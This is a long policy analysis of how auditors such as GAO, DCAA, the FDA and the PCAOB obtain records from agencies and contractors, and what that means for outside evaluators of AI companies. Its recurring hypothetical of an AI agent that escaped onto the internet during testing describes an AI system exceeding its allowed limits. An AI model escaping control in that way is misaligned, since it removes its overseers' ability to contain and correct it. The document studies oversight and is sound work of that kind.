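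The override needs a short list of exceptions because some secrets deserve protection. The grand jury procedure is a useful example: the Attorney General must grant access unless one of the listed harms is likely. But one of the five harms is "significant impairment of the trade or economic interests of the United States". If a law on AI companies included that phrase, a company could argue that it covers almost any damaging disclosure, on the grounds that the disclosure would help foreign competitors.

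The company should also have to give a written reason for each record it withholds. GAO's statute has a similar requirement but no penalty for ignoring it, as the Cheney dispute showed. Under a stronger rule, a company that did not give its reason on time would lose the exception. For logs with tens of thousands of entries, the company could give one reason for a group of similar entries if it listed every entry and let the evaluator inspect a random sample.

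Someone other than the company then has to decide whether the reason is good enough. A judge could read the disputed pages in private, with help from a technical expert who has no ties to either side. Whoever decides this should also settle disputes about relevance, and the law could require them to accept the evaluator's view unless it is plainly unreasonable. That would make it much harder for a company to copy the Homeland Security Department's approach.

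Many disputes would be easier to resolve if the duty of secrecy passed to the evaluator along with the record. Section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code already requires GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it had to. GAO staff face the same statutory penalties for leaks as the agency's employees. With a similar rule, an institute could read users' conversations to find out what an agent did, while the users kept their legal protection against wider disclosure. A nonprofit's staff would need to face those penalties too, or the company would have a fair reason to refuse them access.

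## Delay, partial answers and penalties for refusing

Narrow exceptions to an auditor's right of access help the auditor only if the agency holding the records claims one. In 2025 and 2026, many US agencies withheld records from GAO without clearly refusing. They answered late, sent only part of what GAO had asked for, or stopped replying. This is hard to challenge in court because the agency can say it is still cooperating.

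### GAO's audit of six agencies

President Trump created DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, in January 2025. His executive order required agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress feared that sensitive data might leak, and asked GAO to check which systems DOGE's teams could use at six agencies and whether the teams followed security rules. GAO worked on the audit for 18 months and published its report, *DOGE* (2026), on 29 September.

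Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal data and covered contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO could not determine what the teams could do in those systems, for example whether they could view or change personal data. The other two agencies did not answer when GAO asked which systems their teams could use. The table combines GAO's summary with details from Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

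| Agency | What GAO received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Levels of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four had security training | Proof of training for the rest of the team |
| Department of Education | Security rules signed by five of six team members | The sixth signature, and how much access two members had |
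| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Proof that one background check was under way and another took place in 2017 | Whether the 2017 check had a favourable result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Some information about which systems the team could use | Anything about security controls |
| Small Business Administration | No answer about systems or controls | Both subjects |
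| Department of Veterans Affairs | No answer about systems or controls | Both subjects |

Two agencies challenged GAO's authority. NOAA's general counsel said GAO could not carry out an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, who leads its minority party members. The SEC thought only a committee or its chair could request one, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a post on a satirical blog and therefore a weaker source.

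This argument looks weak, because section 717 of title 31 lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation without a request from Congress. But it could still matter in court, because Judge Bates counted the lack of a committee request against GAO in the Cheney case, and a request from the minority is not a committee request either. An AI law could avoid the argument by letting the institute open inquiries itself and stating that a company must answer regardless of who suggested the inquiry.

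The CFPB, the Education Department and the SEC also cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO answered that neither reduced its right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained and protected such information before. An AI law should expressly rule out pending lawsuits as an excuse, because a company will probably face them after any serious incident, when its logs matter most.

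GAO appears not to have sued any of the six agencies or sent them a demand letter, which would have set a deadline for them to respond. GAO has not explained why, but a change in its leadership may be one reason. The Comptroller General's term ended in December 2025, and an acting head signed GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* the following month. Another possible reason is that GAO needs agencies' cooperation for most of the work behind the 671 reports and other products it published in the 2025 fiscal year.

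Leaders of the Government Accountability Office prefer to negotiate. At a staff meeting in May 2026, they advised auditors to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies, but also to track deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). Narrowing requests is sensible if an agency is overworked, but an agency that wants to obstruct the audit can delay until auditors narrow each request.

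### How partial answers protect the record holder

In another DOGE review, the Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO much of what it asked for. But it withheld screenshots and refused a routine walk-through meeting, both of which GAO needed to corroborate the department's account of DOGE's access. When a GAO lawyer offered ways to protect the material, a department lawyer replied about two hours later that its position had not changed and that it wanted to close the audit. The Washington Post's account of these emails, carried by the Daily Herald as *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*, also quotes the department's defence that it had provided "extensive information". That may well be true, but providing many documents does not mean GAO could verify the department's account of DOGE's access.

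The White House also gave GAO a partial answer during a review of DOGE's staff, saying that DOGE personnel received the same ethics training as other White House employees but not providing the training records. Ten of 25 agencies gave GAO nothing. MeriTalk reported that nine supplied records covering 64 people. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reported that GAO found nearly 150 others through court filings and public information. An AI company could similarly assure an institute that it had tested every model for sabotage but not provide the results.

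An agency can also withhold information and then criticise the auditor's report as incomplete. Reg Report's *GAO stands by report on reorg status of CFPB* (2026) describes how the CFPB refused to meet GAO during a separate review of its reorganisation and did not provide the requested information, citing litigation. GAO had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases. The bureau then complained that the draft was "full of biased and incomplete information", in a letter quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). GAO responded that it had given the bureau several chances to supply any information it thought was missing.

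Long delays can also happen without any plan to obstruct. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that Defense Department staff had taken 10 to 23 months to give GAO certain highly sensitive information. The department had no transparent process for such requests and had trained its staff poorly. GAO was also partly at fault, because it had not always asked the department's liaison staff for help. An outside auditor cannot easily tell disorganization from deliberate delay, so a deadline that applied only to bad-faith delays would be hard to enforce.

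Delay raises the auditor's costs, though it may cost the agency nothing. GAO staff told NOTUS that it makes each audit more expensive, and Congress has kept GAO's main budget at $811.9 million for three years. The subject of an investigation can also disappear before the auditor gets answers. Although some DOGE staff may have continued their work, DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, almost three months before GAO reported that it could not establish what the teams had been able to do. AI companies replace models even faster.

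These cases don't show how often GAO meets resistance. Its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that GAO gets what it needs for most of its work, but that it does not track how many audits run into access problems. An AI institute could do better by publishing the date of every request and answer, so that legislators could see how often each company was slow to respond.

### What GAO found at the Treasury

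GAO's review of the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles most federal payments, shows what the audit of the six agencies might have produced. The review, *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026), covers the Treasury DOGE team's access between 20 January and 11 April 2025. GAO identified 14 security controls that applied to this access and compared them with the bureau's rules and records.

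The DOGE team had broad access to information in three payment systems. The bureau had given one DOGE employee a laptop without making sure the employee agreed to follow the security rules. It had also failed to set up its security tools to block payment data from leaving unencrypted. FedScoop reported that nobody had told a DOGE employee who left unexpectedly about the duty to protect data after leaving.

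Access let GAO identify specific failures and make six recommendations for fixing them. The bureau accepted three and did not say whether it agreed with the rest. By September the bureau had implemented none of the recommendations, and GAO's access gave it no power to make the bureau fix the failures.

The Treasury case also shows why the missing records at the other agencies matter. At the Treasury, the fact that one employee had not agreed to the security rules was enough for a finding. At the Education Department, GAO had signed rules from only five of six people.

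### What a published scope limitation achieves

GAO could not determine whether the six agencies had protected their data. It published a scope limitation stating that Congress and the public "lack assurance" about the agencies' controls. US government auditing standards require auditors to have sufficient, appropriate evidence for their conclusions, so GAO could not treat a missing document as proof of wrongdoing.

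A useful scope limitation identifies the open question and the record that would have answered it. GAO did this well with the sixth signature at the Education Department and the 2017 background check at the SEC. It also put the limits of its National Labor Relations Board review in the report's title. GAO found no evidence that, between 16 April and 25 July 2025, DOGE staff had used the computer systems they had requested. A whistleblower had alleged on 14 April that DOGE staff had broken into other systems after arriving in March. GAO did not review that earlier period and noted that the board's inspector general was investigating. A reader who overlooked the dates might think GAO had rejected the allegation.

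Publicity works best when someone with power over the agency wants to act on it. In 2024, GAO reported that the Education Department under President Biden had regularly delayed responding to its requests. After members of Congress intervened, GAO exposed errors that had led to 432,000 fewer applications for federal student aid. The DOGE report gave members of Congress similar material, but those who had requested it were Democrats, who did not control the committees. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already called for subpoenas, which her party could not issue alone.

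An AI company may care more than an agency does about a critical report, because its customers and investors can leave. OpenAI seemed to care when METR's drafts listed gaps. But a company might prefer a finding of "could not determine" to a description of what its agent did. If the missing logs are damaging enough, the prospect of publicity gives the company a reason to keep withholding them.

A scope limitation has more force when another law attaches a consequence to it. Companies listed on US stock markets must file audited accounts, and the SEC generally does not accept accounts if missing evidence prevented the auditor from giving an opinion. A company that withholds invoices from its auditor therefore risks losing its listing, even if the auditor does not sue.

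### Delay as a violation in drug inspections

The law behind the US Food and Drug Administration's factory inspections originally had a drafting mistake that an AI law could easily repeat. It made refusing an inspection a crime, but also required inspectors to get permission before entering. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court held that this was too confusing to support the conviction of an apple processor who had turned inspectors away. Congress removed the permission requirement the next year.

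A criminal penalty does little against the owner of a foreign factory. In 2012, Congress added a penalty that applies to the product. Under the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. Selling an adulterated drug in the United States is illegal, and the FDA can stop it at the border without having to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

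FDA guidance, issued in 2014 and revised in 2024, gives examples of conduct that can break the rule, such as leaving an inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents for an unreasonably long time, or handing over only some of the requested records. The guidance also allows for reasonable explanations, so a factory that needs time to translate its records has not necessarily broken the law.

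This rule reduces what a manufacturer can gain by waiting. Suppose a factory has records showing that it faked its purity tests. If delay carried no penalty, the owner could keep selling while the inspector kept asking for the records. Under the 2012 law, the delay can stop sales as effectively as the faked tests would. The owner may still hope that the FDA will accept an excuse, but can no longer count on another month of profit from each month of delay.

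The rule's effect on behaviour is hard to measure, because a factory that cooperates because of it looks like any other cooperative factory. The threat is weaker when patients need the drug. The FDA has sometimes allowed imports of medicines from factories with serious violations, because blocking them could have caused shortages. A manufacturer with no competitors may therefore risk less by delaying.

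### The threat to delist Chinese companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. It reads their audit papers, which record what the auditors checked and found. Chinese authorities, citing sovereignty and state secrets, kept the board from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade. The companies those firms audited could still raise money from American investors.

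The SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers from its investigations. The firms settled in 2015 for modest fines of $500,000 each, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board still could not carry out its inspections in China.

Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened the companies' access to US investors:

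| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The Act requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row |
| December 2021 | The board formally finds that it cannot fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong |
| August 2022 | Five large Chinese state-owned companies announce that they will leave the New York Stock Exchange; two weeks later, the board signs an access agreement with Chinese authorities |
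| September to November 2022 | More than 30 board staff inspect two firms in Hong Kong |
| 15 December 2022 | The board announces that it had complete access and withdraws its 2021 finding |
| 29 December 2022 | Congress shortens the three years to two |
| May 2023 | The board reports serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed |

The May 2023 results are the best evidence that the access was real. If the Chinese authorities had shown the inspectors only a few carefully prepared files, the inspectors would probably have found fewer problems.

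The law put pressure on people who could influence the Chinese government. The SEC had identified more than 150 companies at risk, and their owners stood to lose a great deal if American investors could no longer trade the shares. The SEC also had to impose the trading ban once the count was complete, so Chinese officials had less reason to hope for another settlement.

The board treated partial access as failure. It insisted on choosing the firms and audits itself, seeing complete, unredacted papers, and interviewing anyone involved. It did not accept a written agreement to these terms as sufficient, and tested whether they were kept before withdrawing its finding.

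The law was probably not the only cause. China's economy was weak in 2022 and its government wanted to reassure foreign investors, so a smaller threat than usual might have been enough to make it compromise. The five state-owned companies also escaped the board's inspection of their future audits by leaving the exchange, and state-owned companies were likely to have some of the most sensitive papers. If China decided that American listings were no longer worth having, the threat would stop working. Carrying it out would also hurt American shareholders who had nothing to do with the refusal.

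### An AI company that sends late, incomplete logs

Suppose the institute demands 1,000 transcripts of the escaped agent's work by 21 June. On 20 July, the company sends 700 of them without the agent's written reasoning, and says its staff are still looking for the rest. If the institute has only GAO's powers, it must decide whether this response is bad enough to sue over, while the company keeps using the agent.

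A rule like the FDA's would make both the delay and the gaps violations unless the company had a reasonable explanation. The penalty should apply to the model involved. Blocking only its release would do little in this case, because the agent escaped during testing and the company may never have intended to sell it. The law would also need to let the institute stop the company from running the model internally, except where the investigation required it.

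The institute must also be able to tell what is missing. In this case it knows that 300 transcripts are missing, but a company could claim that the agent produced only 700. The institute could compare the transcripts with a separate record, as METR did with the message board. The law could also follow the oversight board's approach: let the institute choose which runs to examine, and require interviews and complete transcripts, including the reasoning. If any of these were missing, the company would not have complied, however many files it had sent.

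If the company really has lost the 300 transcripts, a ban that lasts until it produces them would never end. The institute could instead require the company to rerun the agent under the same conditions and could assume, when deciding on safeguards, that the missing transcripts were unfavourable to the company. US courts can already tell a jury to presume that electronic records were unfavourable to the party that deliberately destroyed them. For an AI company, the assumption might also need to cover careless losses, because otherwise the company would benefit from keeping poor records.

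The delisting law is a better model for a company that obstructs repeatedly. Each year, the institute could publish a finding on whether it had been able to examine the company fully. After two consecutive years without a full examination, the company would lose a valuable right, such as selling to the government or releasing new models. Two years is far too long to wait after a single incident, so this penalty would have to supplement the ban on running the model. It could still influence a company that treated fines as a running cost, a risk under any law that relies on fines, as the EU's does.

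A company might respond to a ban by leaving the market. This is a serious possibility if a small country or a single US state imposes the ban, but much less likely if the United States or the whole EU does. Officials may also be reluctant to switch off a model over missing logs if hospitals and government departments depend on it, just as the FDA sometimes lets in drugs from bad factories. A ban on the company's next model would be more credible, since nobody depends on it yet.

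With penalties this strong, the company also needs protection against unreasonable demands from the institute. For example, the institute could demand every log the company holds within a few days and declare a violation as soon as the deadline passes. The company should be able to get a quick ruling from a judge on whether the request was lawful and the deadline realistic. The ban could apply before the ruling if the institute had evidence of immediate danger, and otherwise only after it. If an appeal always suspended the ban, the company could appeal just to delay it.

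## Auditors' access to the records of private contractors

US government auditors have a legal right to read some records of private companies that sell to the government. Congress created most of this right by requiring federal contracts to include an access clause. This right is the closest American precedent for auditing an AI company. Courts have made contractors show what their products cost to make, but have let them withhold research records and internal reviews, which are the records most like an AI company's safety tests.

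### What the access clauses cover

Two bodies matter most for defense contracts. GAO audits them for Congress, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which is part of the Defense Department, checks the costs that companies charge the department. The U.S. Code's *Examination of records of contractor* gives them different rights:

| | GAO | DCAA |
|---|---|---|
| Which contracts | Those awarded without sealed bids | Mainly those whose price depends on costs or hours worked |
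| Which records | Those that "directly pertain to, and involve transactions relating to," the contract | Records that help verify costs, as courts have read the law |
| What else | Interviews with current employees about those transactions | Inspection of the contractor's plant |

Both rights end three years after the final payment, and neither applies to small contracts. GAO has the same right over civilian agencies' contracts.

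The statute defines records to include computer data, so an AI company's logs qualify. But GAO's right of access does not require a contractor to create or keep records it would not otherwise have. A company could therefore continue routinely deleting its logs unless another law or the contract required it to keep them.

Companies that sell standard commercial products, which probably include most AI subscriptions, sign a shorter clause that requires them to make records available at their offices at all reasonable times (Federal Register, 2025). Officials can accidentally remove access rights when they simplify contracts this way. In 1995, officials noticed that their draft rules left GAO out of some commercial contracts, and proposed an extra paragraph "to remedy this oversight" (Federal Register, 1995).

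If a company ignores the clause, GAO can subpoena the records. The harder question is which records the clause covers.

### Bowsher v. Merck

In the early 1970s, some senators wanted to know how much profit drug companies made. Merck and five other companies cooperated with the first stage of a GAO study, but Merck worried about handing over cost data for the second. GAO at first agreed to keep each company's data anonymous, but two senators insisted on publication, and in August 1974 GAO instead sent the six companies formal demands.

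GAO based its demand to Merck on four contracts from 1973, under which Merck had sold drugs to the Defense Department and the Veterans' Administration. The contracts had fixed prices, so Merck bore the risk if its costs rose. The prices came from Merck's public catalogue or from competition rather than negotiation, and the government had not asked for cost data. GAO wanted records of materials, labour, overhead and other company costs to check whether the prices were reasonable. Merck asked a court to declare that GAO had no right to them.

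The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983) depended on the meaning of the word "directly". The original 1951 bill would have let GAO see any "pertinent" records. Representative Hoffman, who opposed the bill, got "directly" added to limit "snooping". Justice O'Connor concluded that Congress had wanted both to expose waste and to protect companies' privacy, and that the Court had to draw a line between the two.

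The Court allowed GAO to inspect Merck's records of direct costs, meaning the costs of making and delivering the drugs, including quality control. GAO could not inspect records of research, marketing, distribution and administrative costs, except where Merck had itself assigned such costs to the contracts. The government had argued that these records were pertinent because its payments helped fund the research. The Court replied that a company pools all its income, so this argument would let GAO inspect nearly every record the company had.

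GAO's partial victory gave it little access. The government suggested that direct costs might make up as little as 9% of a drug's price. In that case, GAO could check $9 of costs on a $100 purchase, but not how much of the other $91 went to research, advertising or profit.

GAO did win an important point about motive. Merck said that GAO was really studying the whole industry to please a few senators. The Court answered that GAO could use any records the clause covered for such a study, no matter who had suggested the request. An AI company could make the same complaint about an institute that opens an inquiry after a politician's letter, and this part of the ruling would help the institute.

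A different group of seven justices agreed on each half of the result. Justice White, joined by Justice Marshall, would also have let GAO see research and marketing records if it could prove that those costs had probably had a direct and substantial effect on the price. The majority preferred a clear rule and called this test unworkable, because the two sides would end up in court over close cases. White's test suits the purpose of the audit much better, since the costs in the records GAO was denied may account for most of the price. But the majority had reason to fear litigation, as this dispute had already lasted more than eight years.

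Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have given GAO none of the cost records. He pointed out that the statute refers to the contract, not the product. Merck's formulas and research notes might pertain to its drugs, he wrote, but they had nothing to do with an agreement to buy at the catalogue price. A lawyer for an AI company could argue that a safety test likewise concerns the model, not the terms on which a department bought it.

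The ruling interprets a statute, which Congress could change. Merck did not dispute that Congress could make contractors disclose all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. The Court also said that a company whose contract reimburses its costs cannot complain when auditors examine its overhead, because it has asked the government to pay for that overhead.

### The Newport News cases

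Newport News Shipbuilding, which built and repaired ships for the Navy, had many contracts of that kind. About 98% of its work was for the government. Its nine internal auditors reviewed how well its departments worked and advised management on improvements. In 1986, DCAA subpoenaed the auditors' schedules, working papers and reports, and the company refused to hand them over.

In January 1988, the Fourth Circuit ruled for the company in *United States of America v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company*. It held that DCAA could subpoena objective cost information, such as invoices and time logs, but not the internal auditors' "subjective evaluation" of the company. The audits also covered whole departments and did not relate to any particular contract.

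DCAA argued that it was paying for the internal auditors through overhead charges and needed to see whether it was getting its money's worth. The judges said that by the same logic DCAA could read the work of the company's lawyers and board members, whose salaries were also overhead. They let DCAA check the cost of the audits but not read the findings. They also accepted that internal auditors may need confidentiality to be candid.

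In December the Fourth Circuit decided a second case of the same name in DCAA's favour. DCAA had subpoenaed the company's federal tax returns and financial statements, and the company objected that it had not used them to calculate its charges. The judges thought this made the documents useful. For example, a contractor might charge the Navy for a whole warehouse while renting out half of it. The rent would appear in the financial statements, and DCAA could compare them with the bill. Confidentiality was a weaker objection here because the documents contained facts and figures, and DCAA does not publish them or show them to competitors.

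Together, the rulings let auditors check what a contractor tells them against independent records, as long as they are testing its costs. For wider inquiries, the first ruling pointed to the Defense Department's inspector general, who can subpoena whatever is "necessary" to investigate fraud, waste and abuse. Both sides appeared to agree that the inspector general, under this broader statute, could have obtained the shipyard's internal audits, which the department's auditors could not.

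### How contractors and Congress responded

The first ruling had far more influence than the second. More than 20 years later, DCAA officials acknowledged to GAO that they had not used a subpoena to get internal audits or other company documents since 1988. GAO's *Defense Contract Audits* (2011) examined seven large contractors, which had carried out 1,125 internal audits in two years. GAO judged 520 relevant to defense contracts and estimated that DCAA had asked for only 115.

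One of the seven companies refused all access, citing the first *Newport News* ruling. Four others let DCAA's auditors read reports and take notes while company staff watched, but not keep copies. Most of the companies that gave access wanted each request tied to an audit of a specific contract or proposal. DCAA struggled to do this because five of the seven companies gave it only brief titles of their internal audits, so its staff often couldn't tell which ones to ask for. An AI evaluator would have the same trouble if a company listed a test only as "safety evaluation 14". A right to internal evaluations should therefore include a right to an index that gives the purpose, date and model version of each test.

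Companies sometimes granted more access under pressure. One that had allowed no access began allowing read-only access after DCAA challenged its policy in 2009. GAO asked for all 520 reports and was able to review 470.

The Senate's version of the 2013 defense bill would then have effectively overruled the *Newport News* decisions, according to the National Law Review. *Déjà Vu* (2013), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that the bill would also have made a contractor's refusal to give access "a basis for disapproving" its business systems, such as its accounting system. Disapproval could have been expensive, because the Defense Department can withhold part of its payments when such a system has serious defects.

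Congress dropped the penalty and responded to the contractors' refusals by placing new documentation requirements on DCAA. The final text, reproduced in Wifcon's *Department of Defense Access to, Use of, and Safeguards and Protections*, required DCAA to record why it needed each internal audit report, what it had asked for and how the company had replied. It also allowed DCAA to use the reports only to evaluate a company's internal controls and business systems. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2014) checked eight requests at random and found complete records for none of them. DCAA later tightened its instructions and began reporting regularly on access.

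Even this modest arrangement may not cover many AI companies. The 2026 defense act exempts "nontraditional" contractors by default from the rules on business systems, certified cost data and allowable costs, according to the accounting firm RSM's *When nontraditional becomes strategic*. Based on the draft text, Inside Government Contracts explained that a company is nontraditional if it has done no defense work under the full cost accounting standards for at least a year. AI companies that sell mainly to the public will often qualify. DCAA then has no business system to evaluate, so it has no accepted reason to ask for internal audits. RSM's list of exemptions does not include GAO's access right.

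### How far internal audits resemble AI evaluations

An AI company's internal evaluations are much like the shipyard's audits. The company's own staff carry them out, mostly for management rather than for a particular customer, and record frank opinions about what is going wrong. An AI company could argue, as Newport News did, that its staff will write less frankly if they expect a government auditor to read their work. This worry is reasonable, because a safety researcher who writes "I don't trust this result" in a draft is helping the company, and might leave it out if the draft could end up in a public report.

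The judges thought DCAA could manage without the internal audits because it already had the invoices and time logs that the shipyard's auditors had used, so it could repeat their work. An outside evaluator usually cannot repeat an AI company's tests, because the company controls the model, the test environment and the computers. If the company also withholds its evaluations, the evaluator has no other way to learn the same facts. A court that followed the judges' reasoning, and not only their result, would have to take this difference into account.

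Internal evaluations also contain far more objective material than the word "evaluation" suggests. Suppose a company runs 500 tests for sabotage and a researcher writes a two-page memo about them. The transcripts and scores are like the shipyard's invoices, and the memo is like its audit report. An exception for opinions would therefore leave the transcripts and scores open to evaluators. It should still let them read the memo, though perhaps not quote it, because the memo may be the only record that a test was faulty.

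A badly run department at the shipyard mostly cost the Navy money, while a badly tested AI model can endanger outsiders. But Congress wrote the access statutes to control spending, so that danger is not a reason for access under them.

### Other transaction agreements

The Defense Department can buy AI through ordinary contracts or through "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many procurement rules and are meant to attract companies that rarely work for the military. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers these agreements for prototypes. A prototype can include a new use of commercial technology.

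If such an agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million, it must normally let GAO examine the records of any company taking part. The wording is surprisingly broad, because it leaves out the phrase "directly pertain" that restricted GAO in the Merck case. But there are several limits:

- The clause is not required for a company that made no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year.
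- If a company's only government deals in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO may see only the types of record that those deals opened to auditors.
- The official in charge of the purchase may waive the clause in the public interest, after notifying Congress and GAO and giving reasons.
- GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

The first limit denies GAO access to the records of newcomers, the contractors the government knows least about. The second can carry over weak access terms from an earlier agreement. If last year's agreement let auditors see only invoices, GAO may be restricted to invoices this year, even if the new project is much larger and riskier. Section 4022 also doesn't mention interviews with employees.

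By July 2025 the department had made AI awards worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department called OpenAI's award a prototype other transaction agreement in its contract announcement, and Anthropic used the same term for its own. Google and xAI may have the same kind of agreement, but that is less certain.

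At that size, all four would be far above the $5 million threshold if they are other transactions. It is hard for outsiders to check whether each one contains the GAO clause. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). An easy improvement would be to publish the access clause of every AI agreement, and every waiver, even where the rest must stay secret.

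The military has since expanded its use of these models, adding ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini in the Pentagon's general AI portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Section 4022 allows the department to follow a successful prototype with a production deal, sometimes without new competition. If that deal is an ordinary contract, GAO's usual access right should apply. If it is another lightweight agreement, a company could argue that the compulsory clause covers only prototypes.

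### India's telecom auditor

In April 2014, India's Supreme Court ruled that the national auditor could examine the revenue records of private telecom companies, which paid the government a percentage of their revenue in return for their licences. The companies had objected that the auditor's job was to audit the government, not private businesses. The court reasoned that the government could not know whether it had received its full share without checking records that only the companies held, and that the companies earned this revenue from radio spectrum, a public resource.

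The court let the auditor examine what determined the government's share, but did not allow a general audit of the companies. With this limited access, the auditor reported in 2016 that six operators had understated their revenue by about 460 billion rupees.

The Indian auditor had a stronger case than GAO had against Merck because the Indian government took a share of revenue and could lose money whenever a company miscounted it. Merck was paid a fixed price, so the US government owed the same amount whatever the company's books contained. The Indian reasoning could also support an audit of an AI company's income if the company had received public computing power or health data in exchange for part of that income, but it would do little for an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model was safe.

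### Three requests to an AI company

An AI company sells a federal department access to its general model, the same one it sells to everybody else. GAO asks the company for its billing records, its logs of the department's use, and the safety tests it ran before releasing the model. The likely answers depend on the type of agreement:

| Request | Fixed-price contract | Contract that reimburses costs | Other transaction with a GAO clause |
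|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Yes | Yes, including overhead | Yes |
| Logs of government use | Probably, at least the totals | Probably | Probably |
| Safety tests of the general model | Probably not | What they cost, but probably not what they found | Uncertain |

GAO's claim to billing records is the strongest, because they record the transactions themselves. Its claim to the logs is nearly as strong. If the company billed the department for two million queries, GAO needs the logs to count them. The company might hand over the count but withhold the conversations, arguing that GAO can check a bill without reading them. GAO could answer that the contract also required a certain quality of service, and that only the conversations show whether the department got it. GAO could also use its separate right to agency records to request any copies the department holds.

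The safety test records would be the hardest for GAO to get. The company would compare them to Merck's research records, since it ran the tests before the contract and for all its customers. GAO's best reply is that Merck also sold its drugs to the general public and still had to let GAO examine its records of production costs, including quality control. But because those were cost records, even a judge who accepted the comparison might let GAO see only what the safety tests cost, not their results. The broader wording of section 4022 gives GAO a better argument, though no court appears to have decided whether it covers records unconnected with the project.

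GAO's chances improve if the contract required the tests, if the company cited them to win the contract, or if they concern a version made for the government. The company could well make such a version. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". Tests of such a version would be much more closely tied to the agreement than tests of the public model. The department's inspector general could probably also subpoena test results as evidence of fraud if it suspected that the company had lied about them.

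The government could avoid most of these arguments by writing a better clause. The judges in the first *Newport News* case said the government could demand even confidential internal audits if a statute or contract specifically authorised it. A clause for AI could cover all internal evaluations of any model supplied under the contract, whether or not the company ran them for that contract. It should include transcripts and drafts, require the company to keep them, and state that auditors may use them to assess safety as well as price. The contract should also settle in advance what auditors may publish, the issue that ended Merck's cooperation.

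A company that dislikes the clause can refuse the contract, and a department that badly wants the model may agree to weaken the clause. The clause would also not cover models the company never sells. The agent that escaped onto the internet was still in testing, so a contract for the company's public model would not give the institute the agent's logs. To get them, the institute would need a law that applies to AI companies whether or not they sell to the government. Such a law would face constitutional objections that Merck, as a willing contractor, did not raise.

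## Who controls what an evaluator may publish

Even with such a law, the company might decide what the institute may publish, so the institute could read every log and leave the public no better informed. Suppose the institute reviews ten of the company's models and finds serious problems in three, and the company blocks those three reports, so the public sees only seven favourable reviews. The company can truthfully say that outsiders examined all ten models, and anyone who doesn't know about the veto will assume that the institute found nothing wrong.

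Readers who know that the company blocked three reports will suspect that the evaluated models did badly, perhaps worse than they really did. This gives the company a reason to allow milder criticism. The right to reveal that a company blocked a report is therefore valuable even to an evaluator with no other publication rights.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and what they sought

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei invited outside evaluators into the company in September 2026, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised outside evaluators "editorial independence". Relying on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

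According to these people, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because someone who spends months inside one company learns which training methods work there and cannot forget them before starting at the next. The two sides discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

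Neither measure requires control over publication. An evaluator who wanted to help a rival would do so privately, so the company would not catch it by reading draft reports. These measures could therefore replace some of the control over reports, but they have drawbacks. Employees may say less when a colleague is in the room. A ban that covered whole organisations, not just individuals, would have prevented METR from examining four companies at once for its Frontier Risk Report.

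Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications. It reserved the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators until they knew its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports, and said it usually cut confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

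Reuters also saw contract documents, but later summaries of its story conflict on what those documents allow. Stan describes a contract in which companies let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this. Reuters may have seen both kinds of contract.

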